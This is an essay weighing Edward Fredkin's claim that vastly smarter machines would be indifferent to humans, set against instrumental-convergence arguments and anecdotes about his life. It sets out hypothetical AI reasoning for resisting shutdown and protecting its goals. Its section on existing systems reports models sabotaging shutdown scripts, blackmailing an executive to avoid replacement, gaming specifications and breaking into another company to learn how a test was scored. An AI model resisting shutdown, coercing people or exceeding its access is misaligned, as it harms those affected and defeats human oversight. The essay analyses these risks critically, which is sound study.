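Fredkin meant his 1977 comparison with squirrels as reassurance, but he also warned McCorduck that a machine a million times smarter than its owner would make a poor slave. The two remarks are compatible, since a machine that no one could control might still have no wish to control people.

In McCorduck's book, Fredkin worried mostly about other people. He expected that a paper boy would one day be able to buy the necessary hardware with a month's savings, and that some "Newton-like person" might develop artificial intelligence in private. He imagined a mad scientist in the mountains of Ecuador. If the breakthrough came at Stanford, he said, the United States might not take over the world, but the Stanford AI laboratory might. McCarthy had suggested asking an artificial intelligence what to do about such dangers, but Fredkin objected that this assumed the good guys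 would have one first.

Fredkin also said that people could not rely on pulling the plug, because a machine that smart could make sure that nobody pulled it, "regardless of its real motives". He was describing only what the machine could do. Still, the phrase comes close to the main objection to his reassurance, which is that even a machine that wanted nothing from people would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

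### Nothing to fight over

The best case for Fredkin's reassurance is that a fight usually requires something both sides want, and the more machines differed from people, the fewer wants they would share. People don't take nuts from squirrels because people have better things to eat. Similarly, machines would not want food, homes or spouses, and people would have no use for whatever Sam and George were discussing.

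Machines would also have plenty of room away from the Earth. They do not need air, and damp air corrodes them. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and less than one part in two billion of that reaches the Earth, so machines that needed a great deal of energy would find nearly all of it elsewhere.

In Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described a future in which machines and people affect each other only lightly and have nothing to fight about. The machines have their own culture in the depths of the sea or in orbit, while a small human population wanders a planet that has mostly gone back to wilderness. Clarke compared the people to the Amish of Pennsylvania, who prosper inside a larger society although they reject much of its technology. He thought the arrangement could last for centuries, until the machines perhaps left for the rest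 of the galaxy.

The Amish, however, are safe because American law protects them and their neighbours mostly obey it, not because their neighbours lack interest in them. The law protects Amish farms, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish children stay at school after the eighth grade. Clarke, who also had doubts, asked what the best human population would be for an automated world run by machines, and noted that one possible answer was zero.

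### The same means for almost any goal

The opposing argument is that machines with very different goals would still seek many of the same things. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He held that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue them.

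*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing advanced AI systems, illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. Its reasons would run roughly as follows:

1. If someone switches the machine off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to prevent that.
2. If someone gives it a different goal, it will also stop calculating, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
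3. Better methods and faster chips produce more digits, so it has a reason to improve both.
4. Chips need matter and energy, and there is always another digit, so it never has enough of either.

The steps would be nearly the same for almost any other open-ended goal. A machine told to calculate a thousand digits of π and stop would have much less reason to take over a power station. Bostrom replied that such a machine might never stop checking its answer, because it could never be perfectly certain that it had finished.

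In this argument, the machine does not care about people. They matter to it only because they own the power stations, can reach the switch and could build a competitor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress this last threat in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a blunt recent statement of this position. Fredkin's own forecast makes the threat worse. If anybody with a paper round could build an artificial intelligence, the first one would have reason to watch everybody. People can safely ignore squirrels because no squirrel can switch off a human being or build a rival to one.

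The Earth would still be at risk even though energy is abundant in space, because the machines would start here and the nearest resources would be the easiest to use. Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Suppose that machines began at that level, using nuclear power, and doubled their use every year. In about thirteen years they would be giving off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The planet would have to become roughly 50 degrees hotter to radiate the extra heat away. That would kill nearly everyone, even though the machines had taken nothing that people wanted. This need not happen, and a sensible machine might move into space long before then.

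### What happened to the chimpanzees

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote that building an ultraintelligent machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke replied in 1968 that this time "we may be the 'other animals'", and told his readers to look at what had happened to them. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, reports Harris's later view that the danger is machines treating people as people treat ants, which they do not hate but harm when the ants get in the way, rather than an army of malicious robots.

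Fredkin's own examples were chimpanzees and squirrels. Conservationists often guess that there were about a million chimpanzees in 1900, though nobody counted them, and there are now probably between 170,000 and 300,000. In 2007, Geneviève Campbell and colleagues repeated a survey of Ivory Coast from 1989 and 1990 and found 90 per cent fewer chimpanzee sleeping nests. The country's human population had meanwhile grown by about half, and farmers had cleared much of the forest, often to plant cocoa. The loss of forest is only part of the explanation, because hunting and disease also kill many chimpanzees. But hardly any of the farmers bear chimpanzees ill will, and neither do the people who eat the chocolate.

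A defender of Fredkin could say that people and chimpanzees compete because they are so alike. Both are apes that get their food from warm, fertile land, which machines would not need. Guinea is a good test of this reply, because it has more western chimpanzees than any other country and some of the world's largest reserves of bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Jessica Junker and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mining could affect up to 23,000 of Guinea's chimpanzees, more than four-fifths of the total. Mining companies and chimpanzees do not want the same resources, but the ore lies under the forest. Conflict can therefore arise without competition for the same thing, because one side can destroy what the other needs while pursuing something else.

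Squirrels have not been entirely safe either. Britain had perhaps 3.5 million red squirrels before Victorian landowners began releasing grey ones from North America to decorate their parks. The greys compete with the reds for food and carry a virus that kills them, and fewer than 300,000 reds remain. The greys have flourished without anyone caring much about them. Animals that people ignore can do well if they happen to suit the world people make, as rats and pigeons also do. Humans might be lucky in the same way, but they need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, and machines would not need to maintain any of these.

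Chimpanzees tend to do better where people take an interest in them. In 2011 Campbell and colleagues reported that monkeys and chimpanzees in Ivory Coast's Taï National Park were more common, and signs of poaching rarer, around a long-established research site. This casts some doubt on Fredkin's view that it is reassuring that machines would not be interested in people.

### Whether machines would pursue what is useful

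The argument so far shows only that energy and security would be useful to a machine. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference that the machine would therefore pursue them. Power may well raise an agent's chance of achieving a goal, a claim the paper calls Goal Realization. But it does not follow that the agent will seek power, because agents have several goals at once and are not always willing to sacrifice the others for one.

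This is a fair criticism. A bank manager could use a stolen million whatever she wanted from life, and she knows where the money is. She doesn't take it because she wants to be honest and to stay out of prison. But prison deters her only because the police are stronger than she is. A machine far more capable than anyone who might stop it would have no such worry, so whether it left people unharmed would depend on whether it had something like her honesty.

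In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) analyses the question with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts that it is very useful for prediction, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether control of a shipping line is more useful than control of a newspaper depends on the agent's purpose. The ranking becomes easier near absolute power, since someone who controls everything controls both. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

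Fredkin's machines would be a million times smarter than people and impossible to unplug, so they come very close to that extreme. Tarsney's doubts are therefore more reassuring about the systems of the next few years than about Sam and George.

### Trade and a little kindness

Machines might also leave people alive because people were useful to them. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 1,000 circuits or mend 100 pumps, while a person can design one circuit or mend one pump. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to mend a pump it could design ten circuits, while a person could design only one. If the machine gives a person five circuits for each pump the person mends, both gain. Economists call this comparative advantage. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argued that the law should let AI systems own property and make contracts,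 so that they would have more to gain from trading with people than from fighting them.

The comparison with ants does not refute this idea. Katja Grace, who studies the future of artificial intelligence, pointed out in 2023 that people would happily employ ants to clean pipes and other awkward places if they could explain the job. Machines and people can already talk to each other. Even Sam, who has given up explaining himself, understands the visitor's question.

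Comparative advantage shows that a machine would do better by trading with people than by leaving them alone, but not that it would do better by trading than by taking what they have. Feeding one person currently takes a world average of about half a hectare of farmland. If a machine could get more value from that land than from the person's work, it would gain by getting rid of the person. Something similar happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers replaced them because tractors did the same work for less than the price of the oats, not because they disliked horses.

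A more hopeful reply is that machines might spare people if they cared about them even slightly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an advanced machine civilisation could do so with a minute fraction of its resources. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that nobody can expect $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault merely because $77 is as small a share of his fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. He is right that the small size of a gift is not in itself a reason to give it. But many rich people give away far more than $77, some of it to chimpanzee sanctuaries, because they care about something besides their own money.

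Fredkin treated the machines' indifference as the safe outcome, but his reassurance is more convincing if they care about people a little. Machines that kept people as pets, as McCorduck remembered Fredkin suggesting, would presumably leave them somewhere to live. But if the machines had no interest in people and found them even slightly inconvenient, they would have a reason to do without them and no reason to keep them.

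Perhaps developers could make machines care about people. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 that they try to build in something like maternal instincts. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Nobody knows how to build in such instincts reliably. But today's language models learn from human writing and then from people's judgments of their answers, so artificial minds need not start out as alien as Fredkin expected. McCorduck rightly adds that it is hard to say what "our" values are, since many people would not recognise one another's, although almost everyone would object to human extinction.

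### What existing systems have done

Nobody can test a vastly superhuman machine yet, but researchers can test whether present systems drop their other aims when one goal becomes hard to reach. In January 2026 *Institutional AI* cited a review that had found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. The review had found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper's explanation is that the systems were probably not sophisticated enough. This may be correct, but someone who rejects instrumental convergence can explain the missing examples just as easily.

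In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow the shutdown, it still did so in 7 of 100. This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, except that nobody had told the model whether the problems or the shutdown mattered more. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same setup and found that the resistance vanished once a sentence in the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The models had apparently been trying to finish their work, as one would expect from the theory of instrumental convergence.

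Anthropic's researchers reported a more worrying result in June 2025. They put sixteen models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email, where each could read that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then attempted it anyway, so knowing enough about human values to describe them correctly did not stop them.

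Outside the laboratory, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to learn how their test was scored. They showed no sign of hostility toward Hugging Face, which seemed to have something they could use. The incident supports the claim that machines can do harm without hostility. It is much weaker evidence about the machines Fredkin had in mind, because these agents were not too advanced for people to discover what they were doing. They were also hardly indifferent to human affairs, since they went to great lengths over a test that people had set them.

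## How seriously Fredkin meant it

Penrose treated Fredkin's claims as a prediction, and so do people who worry about what uninterested machines would do to the world. But Fredkin enjoyed startling people, and he may never have expected anyone to work out how fast Sam and George would have to talk. He may have meant all of it literally, or he may have mainly wanted to unsettle people who were too comfortable about being the cleverest things on Earth. He may also have sincerely believed that machines would go far beyond people, and chosen extreme examples to make the idea vivid.

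The best reason to take Fredkin literally is that some of his wildest claims had come true, so he had less reason than most people to treat his own boasts as jokes. He had been right about reversible computing when nearly all the experts thought it impossible. Licklider, his boss at Bolt Beranek and Newman, told Wright that Fredkin resigned because he wanted to make a startling number of millions in about four years, and then did so on time. The story is probably exaggerated, since Fredkin's company didn't sell shares to the public until at least six years after he left Bolt Beranek and Newman.

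There is also good evidence that he liked to provoke. Wright says one of Fredkin's favourite things to do was to show that everyone had been wrong. His humour was hard to read. When Wright admired a neighbour's Caribbean island from the air, Fredkin replied that it was not as nice as his own, and Wright could only guess that he was joking. Other founders of artificial intelligence also enjoyed shocking people. Herbert Simon liked to ask whether people should vote to let computers replace them if the computers would preserve human values better. According to McCorduck, who recorded the question in her journal in November 1974, he had once nearly been thrown out of a Yale dinner party for asking it.

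However, Fredkin also wrote about machine intelligence where he was unlikely to shock anyone complacent about computers. He never published *On the Soul*, in which he argued that a personal computer could run a human mind. *A New Cosmogony* is about what came before the Big Bang, and mentions his prediction about future machines only as an aside.

His conversation with Wright about God supports the idea that he used extreme examples to express a sincere view. When Wright asked whether some being had created reality to test its theories, Fredkin denied imagining any being and explained, "I'm just using that to talk to you about it." The being was an allegory, but he did believe that something intelligent had probably set the universe going.

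He also freely changed the details of his examples while making the same point. Wright reports that Fredkin compared his evidence about physics to the tracks of an unseen animal, which was Bigfoot one day and a duck another. The talking machines had names in McCorduck's book but not in the *New York Times*, and in the version Penrose remembered, they talked while visitors crossed a room.

### The Fredkin Prize

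Fredkin put money behind at least one of his beliefs by establishing the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 for the first computer program to defeat a world chess champion in a regulation match. Peterson (1997) says in *Science News* that he established it in 1980. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* gives the same date, though both may have relied on one announcement. Wright wrote in April 1988 that Fredkin had founded the prize more than ten years earlier, which would mean 1978 at the latest. Fredkin may have been talking about the prize before he formally set it up, or he may have misremembered, as he did with his first cellular automaton, so 1980 is the safer date.

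Carnegie Mellon University, which ran the prize, paid it in three stages.

| Prize | What the machine had to do | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Play at master level | Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs, which reached that level in 1983 |
| $10,000 | Reach international master status | Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon |
| $100,000 | Beat the world champion in a match | Deep Blue, built at IBM, in 1997 |

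The Chessprogramming wiki dates the $10,000 award to 1989 and says five students shared it. Their machine had improved quickly but unevenly. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize*, a notice in *AI Magazine*, reports that it tied for second place in May 1988 against more than twenty masters, at a tournament named after Fredkin. At the U.S. Open that August, hardware and software faults held it to a tie for eighteenth, but it still beat Igor Ivanov, one of the strongest players on the American circuit.

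Deep Blue, its successor, won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match, so it did not qualify for the prize. It won the rematch in May 1997, and Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane shared the $100,000 that summer. *Deep Blue Team receiving Fredkin prize* (Computer History Museum, 1997) records the award. Fredkin had told Wright that he hoped to have the award raised to $1 million, but it stayed at $100,000, and inflation had roughly halved its value by the time anyone won it.

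Fredkin's chess prize paid for progress along the way as well as for the final goal, which suggests he thought someone might reach it. The offer of a prize alone would be weaker evidence, because a donor who thinks a feat impossible can offer a fortune for the publicity without expecting to pay. In the early 1980s he also funded the Leibniz Prize, another $100,000, for a computer that made a major mathematical discovery, which was closer to his real subject than chess.

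The chess result proved Fredkin right about chess but settled much less about thinking. Early programmers had tried to imitate human players, but could not give the computer enough knowledge to keep it from making serious mistakes. The programs that succeeded examined enormous numbers of moves, and they played better as computers got faster. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon told Peterson that chess had shown that brute force is practical. Patrick Wolff, a former U.S. champion, said that machines could now do in other ways some things that had once required human intelligence, and wondered how many such things there were. Fredkin would have answered that there was no limit, since Wright reports that he strongly believed intelligence could be mechanised without limit. Hsu, who had just won Fredkin's prize money, told reporters to remember that "a computer is a tool".

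### Dates and precautions

Fredkin was much vaguer about when machines would think. In 1963 he put the ascendancy of artificial intelligence in the "far future", and in 1977 he put his talking computers in the "distant future". His only dated predictions, for household robots, were badly wrong.

Fredkin had a respectable reason to avoid dates. In about 1980 he thought that a VAX might already be powerful enough, and he imagined a lone Newton making the breakthrough in private. Both remarks suggest that he believed the missing ingredient was an idea, and nobody can predict when someone will have an idea. Simon was bolder. In 1965 he declared that within twenty years machines would do any job a person could do, and McCorduck observes that they had not done so in fifty. Fredkin avoided that embarrassment, but he risked nothing by being confident in a forecast that had no date and so could never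 be late.

Fredkin prepared for nuclear war, which was part of the reason he bought an island. Similar preparation for intelligent machines would be strong evidence that he expected them. In his best-known remarks about artificial intelligence, he described specific fears, such as a mad scientist or a single laboratory getting it first, and the aim of making the future more secure for human beings, but he gave no plan. The remarks are weaker evidence than the island, though it would be unfair to make too much of the difference, since an island that might protect him from fallout would not protect him from a machine that nobody could turn off.

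Fredkin's dealings with the Soviet Union are harder to interpret. He told Hendrie that he had helped to end Ryad, a project in which 140,000 people in the Soviet Union and its allies were copying IBM's computers. He had found that they could not make the machines in useful numbers, and he argued that the Soviet Union should buy computers instead. Most people who expected computers to decide who ruled the world would not have encouraged their country's main rival to get better ones. Fredkin was afraid of one group having artificial intelligence before anyone else, which may explain his advice. Or he may have thought that the breakthrough was a long way off.

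### A confidence he had practised

Wright says Fredkin talked softly and coolly, with "a kind of high-tech fervor". Fredkin knew that some scientists hesitated to invite him to conferences in case he said something embarrassing. He brought up the possibility that he was deluding himself, but said he didn't think it was a major factor and that others might disagree. Wright found this disarming, and was surprised at how hard it was to doubt Fredkin in person.

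Fredkin told Hendrie where his confidence came from. When he was about eleven, he tried to attend a rehearsal of the Los Angeles Philharmonic, where his uncle was a violinist, and a guard chased him away. His uncle gave him a note to show the guard. The next time, the same guard let him walk straight in, and Fredkin was already sitting near the front when he noticed the note was still in his pocket. He concluded that he had looked as if he belonged because he felt he belonged, and he deliberately made this part of his personality. He also learned to assume he would succeed, even when looking for parking. He drove right up to the theatre before looking for a space, and claimed this worked about 95 per cent of the time.

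So a listener could infer very little about how good his reasons were from how sure he sounded. But he was not bluffing. In the story, he got past the guard because he had forgotten he might need an excuse. Wolfram noticed a similar certainty in him, which he calls almost childlike. Every few years Fredkin would announce dramatic progress in physics, such as having "found the electron". Wolfram would ask for details and explain why it could not work, and Fredkin would soon be telling a story about something else.

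Fredkin could also be very sceptical about computers, and he pressed unwelcome opinions on people who could hurt him. When he was director of Project MAC, IBM agreed to give him about $5 million to spend over four years in return for advice from MIT's researchers. He took 23 people to hear about Future Systems, a secret project to replace everything IBM made. Many of his colleagues were excited, but he decided the project was a form of group insanity and began saying so to IBM's staff. The company arranged a debate in its boardroom between him and the project's leader, Bob Evans. Two weeks later it cancelled the project, and Fredkin took the credit.

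This is Fredkin's own account, and he was still exaggerating in 2006 when he said that nobody could yet achieve the project's goals. One goal was a system that kept running while its owner replaced processors and upgraded the software, and linked mainframes could more or less do that by then. But if he had only wanted to be outrageous, he would hardly have risked $5 million to tell IBM that its plans were too ambitious.

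### Sussman's doubts

In a *New York Times* obituary quoted by MIT News, Gerald Sussman, a colleague at MIT, said Fredkin had "more ideas per day than most people have in a month." Sussman added that most of the ideas were bad and that Fredkin would have agreed, which is probably true. People who knew Fredkin complained to Wright that he had great ideas but did not develop them, and he once showed a friend a cartoon that made the same point. In it, a beaver looks at a huge dam built by people and explains that he didn't build it, but it is based on an idea of his.

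Any single remark of Fredkin's might therefore have been one of that day's bad ideas, so the ones to take seriously are those he held for years. In 1963 he was already describing artificial intelligence as a stage of evolution, and in 1992 he still expected machines to differ from people in the quality of their intellect. He told the story of the talking computers for a much shorter period, from 1977 to about 1982, and it does not appear in Wright's long 1988 profile.

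Sussman also doubted that Fredkin believed even in digital physics. This is hard to accept, because Wolfram heard him defend the theory for forty years. Wright reports that several students gave up working on it after friends warned them that it would ruin their careers, and some professors at MIT thought Fredkin's work unworthy of the university. He could have avoided much of this by saying only that the universe behaves like a computer, but he refused.

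Even if Sussman was right, his doubt would not apply to artificial intelligence. Almost nobody else believed that the universe was a cellular automaton, whereas Minsky, McCarthy and Simon all expected machines to think. Fredkin needed much less conviction to agree with his friends than to defy the physicists. But his devotion to physics does not prove that he was equally devoted to his opinions about Sam and George, which took up far less of his life.

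Fredkin wrote little about intelligent machines, but that is not evidence of insincerity either. Wright noted in 1988 that Fredkin had published nothing on digital physics, the theory he cared about most. Fredkin said he was not terribly interested in publishing. Norman Margolus, a physicist who worked with him, thought Fredkin usually had another wonderful idea by the time he finished a second draft.

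### How McCorduck took him

McCorduck was a sympathetic listener. She began as a friendly sceptic about artificial intelligence, but in November 1974, while working on *Machines Who Think*, she wrote in her journal that she might welcome a new form of intelligence living with people. She covered Fredkin alongside the field's founders in the book, although he had written no major program, so she evidently thought his speculations worth preserving.

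Her 2019 memoir better shows how seriously she took them. She introduces Kurzweil's forecasts with the warning that he is a professional futurist and that "It's his job to be provocative." She discusses Fredkin next, without such a warning, and treats his bored machines as a real possibility. She then turns to the philosophers, who in her view had spent decades on parables meant to prove that machines weren't really thinking and had only lately begun to pay serious attention. She was willing to criticize friends. She adored Simon, but still asks what drove him to "such farfetched stuff" as his predictions of 1957 and 1965.

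She makes no similar complaint about Fredkin, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But she gives him only a sentence or two, written from memory more than forty years later, and her version of the remark about pets includes the word "maybe". He sounds as if he was trying out the idea.

### What he probably meant

Fredkin almost certainly meant it when he said that machines would surpass people. He repeated it to very different audiences for decades, paid for prizes that rewarded progress towards it, and worried about who would build such machines first. The people he knew also found it the least eccentric of his claims.

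He was sincere about the importance of artificial intelligence too, at least in ranking it with the appearance of life. The comparison with the creation of the universe looks more like showmanship, because his two versions of the list differ on it, and he would probably have settled on one if he had thought carefully about the ranking.

Fredkin was more tentative in claiming that machines would lose interest in people. In McCorduck's book he guesses and suspects this, while he asserts other claims outright, and it does not fit well with the idea of machines keeping people as pets. But he may have found it easy to believe because it resembled his own temperament. Wright noticed that Fredkin did most of the talking at meals and had little curiosity about other people's minds unless they shared his interests, which few did. His wife, Joyce, held her hand flat just above her head to show Wright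 where Fredkin was. She explained that he was not looking down on anyone, but "just going along his own way". Sam is much the same, civil but with nothing to say. The resemblance makes it more likely that Fredkin was sincere, but it does not make his prediction more reliable, since a machine need not have his temperament.

Fredkin's numbers were mostly rhetorical. He could easily have calculated how much information two computers might exchange in a second, but the way he varied the story suggests that he never did. "A million times smarter" is not a quantity, because there is no unit for it. The exception is his remark about how quickly computers were getting cheaper, since he knew their prices from buying, selling and programming them for most of two decades.
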